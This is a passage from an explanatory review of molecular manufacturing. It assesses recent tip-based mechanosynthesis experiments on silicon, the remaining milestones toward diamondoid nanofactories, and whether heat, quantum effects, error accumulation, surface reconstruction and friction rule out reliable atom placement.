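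In 27 of 28 trials, exactly one hydrogen atom left the probe. In the other trial the tool broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

That count includes removals of the wrong atom. According to the paper's supplement, only 20 of the 27 removals took the intended one. When the team then tried to remove a second atom nearby, all 24 attempts took exactly one hydrogen, 21 of them from the right place. Aiming is hard partly because the tool can image single pairs of silicon atoms before it loses its iodine, but only whole rows afterwards, so the operator has to work out the exact position from the earlier image while allowing for drift. The operator can repair some misses by scanning over the empty site to make it hop to the other atom of its pair. These figures come from early tests, but a builder who needs a particular atom removed should expect a success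 rate nearer to 71% than 96% on the first attempt.

### Adding carbon

The same tool can also transfer its two carbon atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported placing them at chosen sites on a hydrogen-covered silicon probe (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

The silicon atoms on this surface form rows of pairs with troughs between the rows. The team first used voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms that faced each other across a trough. They then removed the iodine from the tool, centred the tool under the gap, set the voltage to zero and brought the two sides together as before. The outer carbon bonded to one of the exposed silicon atoms. Calculations had put this new bond and the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom so close in strength that it was hard to predict which would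 break. When the probe withdrew, the bond to the germanium broke. The carbon pair then tipped over and bonded to the silicon on the other side, forming a bridge across the trough.

Placing the first two-carbon bridge worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Placing a second bridge beside it worked in 71 of 73. Pushing a fresh tool against one of the finished bridges added two more carbons, making a four-carbon chain, in 45 of 49 attempts. Extending the neighbouring bridge in the same way worked in 27 of 32. If the steps succeed or fail independently, performing all four in a row would produce the complete eight-carbon structure about 70% of the time. These success rates are impressive for a laboratory but far too low for making a product with billions of atoms.

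The largest pattern in the paper is an X made of nine bridges, 18 carbon atoms in all. Single bridges stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool wrongly took a hydrogen atom from beside the target. The last and least successful step also repeatedly gave the same wrong product. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have bonded to the neighboring finished chain, or that the new chain did so after its release. Either way, a more crowded site offers more things to react with, and a diamond part under construction would be more crowded than this.

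This tool usually produces the right reaction on this carefully prepared surface, although Smalley had written that pushing two molecules together with an arm would usually produce the wrong one. The bond between one carbon pair and the next matters most, because building a solid, rather than just placing carbon pairs on a surface, requires attaching new material to what has already been added.

### Taking silicon away

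A third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), showed that preparing the surface made a large difference. The team used the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen and no prepared gap. The tool transferred its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), compared with 184 (93%, coincidentally also out of 197) on the prepared surface in the May paper. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The 107 successes also include three different arrangements of the carbon, whereas all 184 on the prepared surface produced the intended structure, so the difference in control is larger than the percentages suggest. Because the outcomes were so uncertain, the team was limited to sequences of about five steps.

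The researchers then redesigned the tool to do the unwanted reaction on purpose. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon made the cage hold its carbon pair more tightly, and shorter legs gave the molecule fewer ways to attach to the sample. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind. Changing a few atoms had made an unreliable reaction dependable, which is how Drexler's side had said chemists would deal with the "sticky fingers" problem.

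A result of "100 of 100" is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%. It also describes the kind of reaction and not the state of the surface afterwards, because some pulls dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose nearby. The team could remove the stray atom with another tool, and they call this a preliminary form of error correction. They used these methods to remove about ten silicon atoms, leaving an L-shaped hole.

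CBN has also prepared tools that carry smaller loads. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a CBN researcher, announced a molecule that sits on silicon and presents a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. That is close to the smallest useful building block for carbon structures, but none of the three papers on transfers uses it.

### The Freitas–Merkle milestones

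Since 2006, Freitas and Merkle have kept a public list of what remains to be done. The current version, the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, includes seven experimental demonstrations and two more on working in parallel. Freitas and Merkle ask for the first three "preferably" on diamond which, read literally, allows demonstrations on silicon to count.

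Taleana Huff, Robert Wolkow and colleagues at the University of Alberta did the second item, adding a single hydrogen atom, on silicon in 2017. They picked up a hydrogen atom using electrons, then pressed it onto an empty site at zero voltage. Huff later joined CBN. CBN's papers do not report adding a single hydrogen atom.

| Milestone | Nearest result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hydrogen by mechanical force alone | Barrera and colleagues, 27 of 28 trials | Met on silicon, not diamond |
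| Add hydrogen by mechanical force alone | The Alberta group, 2017 | Met on silicon, not diamond |
| Place two carbon atoms, or another simple hydrocarbon group, by force alone | Cowie and colleagues, 184 of 197 attempts | Met on silicon, not diamond; voltage pulses prepared the sites |
| Carry out two or more operations at or near one site | Neighbouring hydrogen removals; four-carbon chains | Met on silicon, not diamond |
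| Build a new diamondoid structure on diamond by a repeatable sequence | Repeatable sequences on silicon | Not met |
| Build a substantial three-dimensional diamondoid structure | Single chains bridging a trough | Not met |
| Build a curved diamondoid shell with strained bonds | None | Not met |
| Add or remove hydrogen at many diamond sites at once | One tool at a time | Not met |
| Show that other operations could run in parallel on a massive scale | One tool at a time | Not met |

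The most important gap is that CBN has used the tool Moriarty named on silicon but not on diamond. The energies give some reason to expect it to work on diamond too. Diamond holds its hydrogen more tightly than silicon does, but an ethynyl radical binds hydrogen about 1.5 electronvolts more tightly than diamond, so the transfer should still release energy. The method for placing carbon is harder to adapt, because on silicon the two carbons drop into a trough that happens to suit them, while on diamond they have to fit into a tight lattice.

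These experiments produced no part that could be detached and used. The carbon structures are a few atoms long and fixed to the probe. Each tool molecule delivers one load, and the operator then moves to a fresh one, but a nanofactory would have to reload its tools.

The list does not include room temperature, but a factory that had to stay at 4 kelvin would differ greatly from the one Drexler proposed. The warmest operations in the three CBN papers are the silicon removals, at 77 kelvin. Sugimoto's team worked at room temperature in 2008, but with a tip of unknown structure. Experimenters have therefore used tips of known structure and have worked at room temperature, but have not yet done both together.

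Moriarty warned in 2005 that a single successful cycle would not "open the flood gates" for molecular manufacturing. He said *Nanosystems* offers no strategy for getting from first operations on diamond in a vacuum to the later stages. Experiments since then have not supplied one.

### One company's evidence

All three papers come from a company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare competing financial interests and patents, and say their underlying data are not public because they are part of CBN's intellectual property. The Canadian government helped pay for the work. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers, so they are reporting progress on milestones they wrote themselves. Another author, Damian Allis, said on social media that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years, according to Future Timeline (2026). Independent replication would therefore be unusually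 valuable, although none of this makes the numbers wrong.

The papers first appeared as preprints. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), an abstract for a June 2026 congress, listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. Future Timeline reported in the same month that the carbon paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

The teams identified their products by comparing STM images with simulated ones, watching how the tool's own imaging changed after each reaction, and ruling out other structures by their symmetry and calculated energy. Nobody analysed the products chemically. These methods give strong evidence for the missing hydrogen atoms, because other laboratories have studied such sites on silicon for decades and know how they look and behave. The evidence is weaker for the four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before.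 The simulated image of that chain has a feature that the real image lacks, a difference that Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. Blue and colleagues acknowledge that images alone are not enough to determine whether the carbon atoms share a single, double or triple bond.

The yields also depend on choosing good molecules as tools. Many land badly, only some give clear images of a hydrogen-covered probe, and others break during scanning for reasons Barrera and colleagues do not fully understand. An operator can skip the bad ones, but an automatic factory would need a way to recognise them or a supply free of them.

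Whether these are the first examples of mechanosynthesis, as the biography on Somewhereville claims, depends on how the term is defined, which has long been disputed. Under Phoenix's broad definition, Oyabu's team achieved it in 2003. Moriarty's stricter definition gives CBN a much better claim, since its chemists chose and made the reactive molecule in advance. *Mechanosynthesis*, a Biostasis newsletter article, argues that the papers begin to answer by experiment whether physics and chemistry permit reliable positional control outside biology. If the yields hold up, they do permit it for a handful of reactions on cold silicon. Critics who still hold that chemistry forbids all such control now have to explain these results, which do much less to weaken doubts that it extends to diamond parts.

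## Do heat and quantum uncertainty rule out reliable placement?

One of the oldest objections to assemblers is that heat would shake a molecular arm too much for it to hit its target. CBN's experiments barely test this objection. Drexler's machines are meant to run at room temperature, but the experiments ran at 4 kelvin, where thermal motion has about a seventieth as much energy. A related objection is that quantum mechanics makes the positions of atoms too uncertain for anyone to place them. Physicists have formulas for both effects, so they can calculate how often an arm would miss.

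### How far heat moves the tip

An arm behaves like a spring that pulls its tip back towards the aiming point. Pushing the tip sideways by a distance x stores an energy of ½sx², where s is the stiffness in newtons per metre. The chance of finding the tip at x falls with that energy in the same way as the chance of crossing a reaction barrier:

chance of x ∝ e^(−sx²/2kT)

This is the bell curve of ordinary statistics. Its standard deviation, which is the typical distance between the tip and the aiming point, is

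spread = √(kT/s)

At 300 kelvin, the thermal energy kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore has a thermal spread in position of about 0.020 nanometres, and one with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre has a spread of about 0.014 nanometres. Halving the spread requires four times the stiffness.

Both spreads are far smaller than an atom, but a rare large swing can still carry the tip to the wrong atom. Suppose that this happens whenever the tip strays by 0.1 nanometres. That threshold is slightly strict, because neighbouring hydrogen atoms on one common diamond surface are 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip has to stray by about 0.125 nanometres to be nearer to the wrong one. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, 0.1 nanometres is 4.9 standard deviations, and the tip strays that far along one axis about once in a million times. At 20 newtons per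 metre it is 6.9 standard deviations, and the chance drops to about 4 in 10¹², so doubling the stiffness cuts misses along that axis by a factor of more than 200,000. The tip can also stray along the other axis of the surface, which raises the two figures to about 6 in a million and 3 in 10¹¹.

A small aiming error can undo this gain. If the arm with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre aims 0.03 nanometres off centre, its miss rate along one axis rises from 4 in 10¹² to about 6 in 10 million. These rates also describe only a single instant. If the intended reaction is slow, the tool will swing back and forth many times before it reacts, and one of those swings may take it to a neighbouring site that reacts faster. The rates are a fair guide only if the intended reaction is about as quick as the wrong one would be.

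Even in a vacuum, parts shake at any ordinary temperature because their own atoms vibrate, as Jones points out in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Cooling reduces the errors this causes. At 77 kelvin, the arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would miss about 3 times in 10²², roughly the same rate as if it were four times as stiff at room temperature.

### Arms, tools and mountings

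The stiffness of an arm depends on its material and even more on its shape. For a solid round rod fixed at one end, the sideways stiffness at the other end is

s = 3πEd⁴ / 64L³

where d is the thickness, L the length, and E the stiffness of the material itself, about 10¹² pascals for diamond. A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick comes to about 120 newtons per metre. Those are the outside dimensions of the arm in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle report them in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They give the arm about four million atoms, a third of what a solid rod of that size would contain, so the real arm would be partly hollow and also softer.

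A diamond rod 50 nanometres long and 2 nanometres thick has a sideways stiffness of only about 0.02 newtons per metre. Heat would make its free end wander by half a nanometre, several times the length of a bond. Jones is therefore right that "even diamond may not be stiff enough" if the part is slender. A designer can avoid this problem by loading slender rods along their length, because they are much harder to compress or stretch than to bend. A diamond strut 100 nanometres long and 5 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 200 newtons per metre end to end, but less than 0.1 sideways. Freitas and Merkle use this kind of bracing in an assembler design of their own, whose two positioning devices are based on the Stewart platform, a plate held in place by six struts of adjustable length.

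The arm is only one of the springs involved. A chain of parts runs from the tool molecule through the arm, its joints and its base to the frame, and from there to the workpiece, and every one of them can flex. Freitas and Merkle call this the mechanical loop. They compare building with too much thermal motion in it to repairing a wristwatch with Parkinson's disease. The softness of the parts adds up:

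1/s = 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃ + …

Suppose an arm has a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre and the rest of the loop, taken together, has the same stiffness, so the total is 20. If the rest of the loop softens to 13, the total drops to about 10, and misses rise from 4 in a trillion to one in a million, even though the arm is as stiff as before.

Jones made this point about simulations from Nanorex, a company that wrote software for designing molecular machines. The simulated gears visibly wobbled even though the software held the structures still at fixed points. Jones wrote that in a real machine the supports and mountings "will all be just as wobbly" as the moving parts.

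That is true of some supports but not all, because stiffness grows with size. A solid diamond cube 100 nanometres on a side has a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre, so a frame made of such blocks would add almost nothing to the wobble. It is harder to stiffen the parts that cannot be bulky, such as joints, which have to move, and the end of the tool, which has to be narrow enough to reach one site without touching the next. By the rod formula, which is only a rough guide at this size, a diamond tip 1 nanometre thick and 2 nanometres long has a stiffness of about 18 newtons per metre. Shortening it to 1 nanometre raises that to about 150. Moriarty's doubts about slim tools therefore matter here too, because a tool long enough to reach into a narrow gap may be too floppy to aim.

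The same rule limits how far a designer can shrink the machine, because halving every dimension halves the stiffness. Freitas and Merkle write that this source of error "only increases linearly" as devices get smaller. That is true of the mean squared displacement, but the chance of missing by a fixed 0.1 nanometres rises much faster. Halving the size of a machine with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre raises that chance from 4 in 10¹² to one in a million.

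Jones accepts that *Nanosystems* sets out the right method for calculating thermal noise, but he also objects more broadly that it applies the method to only one design, the tip of a positioning arm. Keeping the tip's uncertainty below the width of an atom is necessary but may not be enough, because the rest of the machine also has to work while it shakes. His example is Drexler's electrostatic motor, in which electrons have to tunnel across a gap between parts, as they do in a scanning tunnelling microscope. If the gap varies by 0.02 nanometres, the current varies by a factor of about 1.6 either way, which a motor could probably average out, but if the gap varies by 0.1 nanometres, the current changes about tenfold.

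To settle the matter, Jones asked for evidence about designs, in the form of simulations of moderately complex machines at a realistic temperature, with mountings that were also free to shake. One reader proposed to design a diamondoid clock and see whether its two hands kept turning in the right ratio. In Physics World (2004), Jones had already written that rigid machines break no physical law, but that thermal motion would make close tolerances very difficult to achieve.

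### Quantum uncertainty

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is often quoted as a reason why nobody can place an atom exactly. It actually limits how well an object's position and momentum can both be definite at once:

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the spread in position, Δp the spread in momentum, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The principle allows Δx to be as small as we like, but confining an object more tightly gives it more energy of motion, and the increase is larger for lighter objects. Confining a carbon atom to within 0.01 nanometres takes at least 0.004 electronvolts, about a thousandth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Confining an electron equally tightly takes at least 95 electronvolts, because it is about 22,000 times lighter. Electrons in a molecule are therefore spread out, while the nuclei have fairly definite places. Drexler made the same point in *Engines of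 Creation*, and added that molecules would not exist if atoms did not stay put fairly well.

Even at absolute zero, an object on a spring keeps some motion, which physicists call zero-point motion. For an object of mass m, its spread is

zero-point spread = √(ħ / 2√(ms))

*Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a technical book on proposed medical machines, gives a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a stiffness of 440 newtons per metre for a carbon atom at the end of a single carbon–carbon bond. With these values, the formula gives a quantum uncertainty in position of 0.004 nanometres, less than 3% of the bond's length. Heat hardly adds to this motion at room temperature, because exciting such a fast vibration takes an energy of about four times kT.

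In a whole arm at room temperature, by contrast, thermal motion is much larger than quantum motion. An arm of four million atoms moves as if about a quarter of its mass were at the tip. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, its zero-point spread is 0.0003 nanometres, about a fiftieth of its thermal spread at 300 kelvin. Quantum motion would exceed thermal motion only below about 0.1 kelvin. AccessScience, an online science encyclopedia, likewise describes thermal vibration as "overwhelmingly more important" for nanomechanical parts at room temperature.

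Tunnelling is a more serious quantum effect for a builder. A light particle can cross a barrier without having enough energy to go over the top. For a barrier of height V and width w, the chance of crossing at each attempt is roughly

e^(−2w√(2mV)/ħ)

A hydrogen atom that makes 10¹³ attempts a second to cross a barrier 0.5 electronvolts high and 0.1 nanometres wide tunnels through about once every three seconds. At room temperature this hardly matters, because heat carries the atom over the barrier some 25,000 times a second. At 4 kelvin the atom can cross only by tunnelling. A carbon atom facing the same barrier would take about 10²⁶ years to tunnel through, because the tunnelling rate falls exponentially with the square root of the mass.

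Widening the barrier from 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres increases the time the hydrogen atom takes to tunnel through it from three seconds to about three million years. A designer can therefore suppress unwanted tunnelling by keeping reactive tools a little further from hydrogen atoms they are not meant to touch. Cowie and colleagues list tunnelling as one possible reason their tool sometimes removed a neighbouring hydrogen atom, along with sideways flexibility in the tool and imperfect control of its position.

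### Right place, wrong bond

An arm can put its tool in exactly the right place and still make the wrong product. For example, the reactive group may stay on the tool or bond to the target in the wrong arrangement. At equilibrium, both errors follow the formula given earlier for sticky fingers, e^(−gap/kT), where the gap is now the energy difference between the right and wrong outcomes. At 300 kelvin, an error rate of one in 10¹² requires a gap of about 0.71 electronvolts, and one in 10¹⁵ requires about 0.89 electronvolts.

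Stiffness limits placement errors in the same way. Bending an arm with a sideways stiffness of 20 newtons per metre by 0.1 nanometres takes 0.62 electronvolts, and heat seldom supplies that much. A designer can reduce misses by thickening the arm, which raises this energy. The energy difference between two chemical products is much harder to adjust, because it depends on which atoms are involved.

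CBN's carbon transfer shows how small such a difference can be. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.200 electronvolts for the tool's bond to the carbon and 5.139 for the carbon's new bond to the silicon. The gap of 0.06 electronvolts is less than a tenth of 0.71 electronvolts. It favours leaving the carbon on the tool, yet the carbon nearly always went to the silicon. The calculation used small stand-in molecules, and a real junction breaks under tension at 4 kelvin, where the atoms do not have time to reach equilibrium. A factory that relied on equilibrium at room temperature would need reactions with much larger gaps.

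Cooling reduces the required energy gap in proportion to the temperature, to 0.18 electronvolts at 77 kelvin for one error in 10¹². Self-assembly, which relies on molecules bumping together, benefits little from this. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the American nanotechnology programme, noted that cooling reduces errors but soon makes self-assembly unacceptably slow. Mechanosynthesis can still work in the cold, as it did in CBN's experiments, because the arm supplies the force.

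### How errors add up

If every step has the same chance ε of going wrong, and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance of completing N steps without one is

(1 − ε)^N

A yield of 93%, like that of CBN's first carbon transfer, is quite good for a single step, but 100 such steps in a row would all succeed only about 7 times in 10,000 (0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007). The committee gave this as the reason simple self-assembly cannot make very complex objects. The chance of a critical error grows with the number of parts until almost no product works.

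Freitas and Merkle estimate that the arm described in *Nanosystems* could have an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. At a million operations a second, it would make one mistake about every 32 years. The table compares that rate with the others in this section, assuming that each step places one carbon atom and that a kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms.

| Error rate per step | Share of million-step parts with no mistake | Mistakes in a kilogram |
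|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | Practically none | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 37% | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in 10¹² | 99.9999% | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 99.9999999% | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Even at the *Nanosystems* rate, a one-kilogram product would contain about 50 billion mistakes. Its designer would have to ensure it worked despite some bad parts, as computer memory does.

Existing experiments cannot show error rates anywhere near this low. The tool that Blue and colleagues redesigned to pull silicon atoms out of a bare surface did so in 100 of 100 attempts at 77 kelvin. If its true error rate were 3%, a perfect run of 100 would still happen about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. The result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. (A two-sided test gives the figure of nearly 4% mentioned earlier.) In general, if all N trials succeed, the error rate is below about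 3/N at the same confidence level.

An experimenter would need three trillion trials without a mistake to establish an error rate below one in 10¹² in this way. One of Drexler's devices could do that in about five weeks, but nobody has one. At one trial a minute, the experiment would take almost six million years. For now the *Nanosystems* figure depends on calculation, which covers only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. Cowie and colleagues could not identify a cause for 11 of their 351 outcomes. The committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates such systems would eventually achieve.

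### Buying accuracy

The formula for compounding errors assumes that every mistake stays in the product, but cells correct most of the mistakes they make when copying DNA. The copying enzyme picks the wrong letter roughly once in 100,000 times. A wrong letter fits badly, which slows the enzyme and gives a second part of it time to cut the letter off. This leaves about one mistake in 10 million letters. Other proteins then follow along the new strand, find most of the remaining mismatches, and replace the faulty stretches. The final error rate is about one in a billion or lower, though no single step is nearly that accurate.

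In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield explained how a molecular machine can be more accurate than the energy gap between right and wrong seems to allow. Jacques Ninio reached the same idea independently. It is called kinetic proofreading, and the ribosome is a good example:

1. A carrier with the wrong amino acid binds weakly to the RNA instructions and usually falls off.

2. If a carrier stays on long enough, a helper protein that came with it splits a fuel molecule. This releases so much energy that the step practically never runs backwards.

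3. The carrier now has to hold on for a second time before the ribosome adds its amino acid to the chain. A wrong carrier again usually falls off, and it cannot easily get back in at this stage.

If one wrong carrier in 100 passes each check, only one in 10,000 passes both. Without fuel, every step could run backwards, wrong carriers could enter by the route through which others leave, and the final error rate would be no better than e^(−gap/kT). The cell uses fuel and time to get this improvement, and some correct carriers fall off too.

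The 0.71-electronvolt requirement therefore applies only to a machine that relies on equilibrium and never checks its work. With two independent checks, each needs an energy gap of only about 0.36 electronvolts to reach one error in 10¹² overall. Checking would also improve today's yields. If a builder whose steps fail 7% of the time could detect and undo 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 0.07% to about 93%.

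Correcting mistakes may be the hard part. When DNA is copied, a wrong base at the end of the new strand is exposed, and the old strand still shows which base belongs there. In a diamond part, the controller can compare the surface with its design file, but it needs a way to detect the mistake and a tool that can remove the wrong atoms without damaging their neighbours. It also has to act before the next layer covers the mistake.

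A factory could instead test finished blocks and throw away the bad ones. The National Research Council committee mentions such sorting as a way to supply good parts to the next stage of assembly. It works well if a block contains, on average, no more than about one mistake. If each block takes a million steps, a factory has to build about 2.7 blocks for each flawless one at an error rate of one in a million, and about 22,000 at one in 100,000.

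### Limits and requirements

The formulas for thermal spread, zero-point motion and equilibrium errors hold for every design. For example, a passive part with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at 300 kelvin cannot have a spread below 0.014 nanometres. This physical limit does not by itself rule out reliable placement, because the designer can choose the stiffness, the temperature and the number of checks.

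These choices turn the objection from heat into design requirements. To keep thermal misses along one axis below one in 10¹⁵ at room temperature, the whole loop from tool to workpiece needs a stiffness of about 27 newtons per metre, and the aim must be almost exactly centred. Stiff materials and short, thick or braced parts can provide that stiffness in theory, although the narrow end of the tool leaves little margin. Each reaction must also be favoured over every alternative within reach by 0.89 electronvolts, or the factory must detect and correct its errors.

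The stiffness requirement is easier to check in advance because an engineer can estimate stiffness from the shape of the parts. The chemical requirement has to hold separately for every kind of site in the product, including crowded corners and half-finished edges.

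## Would the parts keep their shape, slide freely and stay clean?

A gear with every atom in the right place is still no use if its surface rearranges afterwards, or if it sticks to the gear beside it. Richard Jones collected doubts of this kind in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which he posted on Soft Machines soon after the Nottingham debate of 2005:

1. Small machine parts may be chemically unstable.
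2. Heat may shake a complex machine too much for its close tolerances, as the previous section discussed.
3. Friction may be higher than Drexler estimated.
4. The machines need a motor, and Drexler gave only the outline of one.
5. The interior has to stay free of stray molecules while raw materials enter and products leave.
6. Nobody has described a believable path from present technology to the finished machines (a later section takes this up).

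Jones suggested research on each point. He told readers to think of the post as his referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years.

Jones did not present any of the six as a physical limit. He had written in Physics World in 2004 that he did not think the rigid approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". He judged it the route least likely to succeed, because it works against the physics of very small things instead of using it. IEEE Spectrum misstated his view when it ran an article by him in 2008, saying on its contents page that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* contrasts that line with the article itself.

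### Graphite skins and strained rings

Drexler and Ralph Merkle's bearing designs show what Jones was worried about. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes one with 206 atoms, in which a shaft turns inside a ring 2.2 nanometres across. Another has 2,808 atoms and bends a modified diamond surface into a closed sleeve, which strains the bonds. Drexler and Merkle checked the larger bearing with molecular mechanics, a method that treats atoms as balls joined by springs. This method can reveal a badly stretched bond, but the user normally decides in advance which atoms are bonded, so it cannot show bonds breaking and the atoms forming a different structure.

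Atoms at a surface often rearrange into a pattern unlike that of the solid beneath, which is called surface reconstruction. They have fewer neighbours than atoms inside the solid, and their unused bonds tend to pair up with each other. In a diamond cube 2 nanometres on a side, about a quarter of the atoms are at the surface. Jones pointed to evidence that some small diamond clusters are most stable with an outer layer of graphite-like carbon.

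A useful part can be metastable, like diamond, if a high enough energy barrier separates it from a more stable form. The rate formula in the first section, a version of the Arrhenius formula, predicts that a single site behind a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts would last about 80,000 years on average at 300 kelvin. In a machine with a billion such sites, the first rearrangement would happen after about 40 minutes on average. Raising the barrier to 1.8 electronvolts would extend that to about nine years.

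Temperature matters just as much. At 400 kelvin, the single site with a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts would last 11 days instead of 80,000 years. A machine heated by its own friction could therefore destroy parts that would be stable at rest.

The proponents' main answer is to cover the surface with hydrogen, which leaves no unused bonds. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied to Jones that most nanodiamond crystals do not turn to graphite if their surfaces are properly treated. An extreme example is adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on the outside. It melts at about 270 °C and crystallises again without becoming graphite.

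A hydrogen coating protects a finished part better than a half-built one, because a builder has to remove hydrogen to add carbon. In their Nanofactory Collaboration list, Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that very few bare surfaces keep their original pattern, and give one face of diamond as the best-known example. They also suggest ways to deal with this reconstruction. Putting hydrogen back reverses it on another diamond face, and a tool's handle can rearrange harmlessly if its working end stays the same.

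A reader of Jones's post thought that a 2006 simulation by Jingping Peng, Freitas, Merkle and others had largely answered the objection. The simulation used more than 10,000 hours of computing to study how tools would place pairs of carbon atoms on a flat diamond surface at room temperature. Jones welcomed it but said it didn't address his question, which was whether the proposed gears and rotors would be stable, both when finished and at every intermediate stage of construction.

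All materials tend towards lower energy, but the height of the energy barrier to rearrangement depends on the structure. Jones said he saw no particular limit on the number of atoms in a part, though he expected restrictions on shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. That objection would apply only to some designs, those with thin, hollow or strongly curved parts. A designer could often choose a more compact shape, but a bearing needs a curved surface, and nobody has yet built a strained diamondoid shell to test.

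### Sliding without rubbing

Small machines have a large surface area for their volume. For a cube of side s the ratio is 6/s, so shrinking the side a thousandfold makes surface forces a thousand times larger relative to the cube's volume. Jones noted that friction and permanent sticking already ruin many of the microscopic machines that engineers carve from silicon.

Friction between perfect surfaces comes from vibration rather than scratching. As one surface slides, its atoms pass over the bumps formed by the atoms opposite. Each bump pushes some atoms aside, and they spring back and keep vibrating. Harrison, White and colleagues simulated two diamond faces in contact in *Investigation of the atomic-scale friction and energy dissipation in diamond using molecular dynamics* (1995), and identified this vibration of the layers at the interface as the essence of friction. The vibrations spread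 through the solid as heat, taking energy from the motion that was supposed to do useful work.

Real bonds stop behaving like perfect springs when they stretch far enough, which lets different vibrations exchange energy. Jones argued that some energy will then always leak from the driving motion into random vibrations. He also wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" where he could compare them with simulations, such as one from Judith Harrison's group in 1992, but he gave no figure for the difference. The 1992 simulation is also not quite a fair comparison for Drexler's bearings, because it slid two identical diamond faces over each other, while the bearings' surfaces are designed not to match.

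Mismatch reduces friction because the bumps on one surface don't fit the hollows on the other. Two identical egg boxes lock together when stacked, but if you turn one and slide it, some of its bumps climb while others descend, and their pushes nearly cancel. Physicists call this structural superlubricity. In the 206-atom bearing, the shaft's pattern repeats six times around its circumference and the ring's repeats fourteen times, so the shaft crosses 42 shallow bumps per turn instead of a few deep ones.

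Experiments support this idea. According to Physics World's *Friction at the nano scale*, single layers of atoms sliding over uniform surfaces show essentially no static friction, the force needed to start something moving. Their sliding friction can be 100,000 times lower than that of an ordinary graphite lubricant.

In January 2026, Han, Peng and colleagues, in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, extended the effect to objects that people can see. They peeled a square of graphite 0.1 millimetres wide from a single crystal and laid it on another crystal, twisted so that the atoms did not line up. With a force of 0.5 newtons pressing down on the square, sliding it took about 5 millionths of a newton, or one 100,000th of the force pressing down. Their headline friction coefficient of about 10⁻⁶ measures the rate at which friction rose as they pressed harder. The effect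 persisted in squares 0.2 millimetres wide, although one theoretical estimate had put the limit at one or two thousandths of a millimetre.

These measurements show that Jones's general worry about sliding surfaces has an answer in at least one material. They say less about diamond bearings:

- Han and colleagues slid their graphite at only 10 micrometres a second.
- Friction per unit area was higher for smaller contacts. By their fitted formula, a contact with a hundredth of the area has about 17 times as much, probably because edges matter more, and a part a few nanometres across is nearly all edge.
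- When they rotated the sliders, some positions locked the surfaces together so firmly that the apparatus could not move them.

Locking is a serious problem for flat sheets. *Persistent incommensurate amorphous/crystalline meta-interfaces enable engineering-grade superlubricity* (2026) reports that twisted layers of molybdenum disulfide readily rotate back into alignment, and that defects and edges also restore high friction. It proposes sliding a disordered solid against a crystal, since the two can never line up. A shaft in a sleeve has a similar advantage, because turning it does not change the number of atomic rows in either part, but the surfaces have to stay intact. *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (2026) describes superlubricity as still largely confined to carefully controlled laboratory conditions, and found that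 high local pressure damaged a coating and ended the effect.

Ordinary diamond suggests how less perfect parts would behave. Diamond films have friction coefficients below 0.05, about as slippery as ice, according to Grierson (2007). But *Tribology*, a commentary on diamond polishing, explains that protruding atoms on two rubbing diamonds pull each other off and leave a disordered layer. If the surfaces are rough enough, friction suddenly becomes substantial. A perfect bearing that loses a few atoms could therefore deteriorate quickly.

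Another solution is to avoid sliding surfaces. In *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), Hogg, Moses and Allis simulated a diamond rotor that hangs between two axles inside a diamond housing. Each axle is a short, straight chain of carbon atoms, and the rotor turns about the chain's single bonds. The complete molecule has 10,345 atoms. The rotor fits the gap closely, so there is little strain, and the energy barrier to turning is about a fifth of kT.

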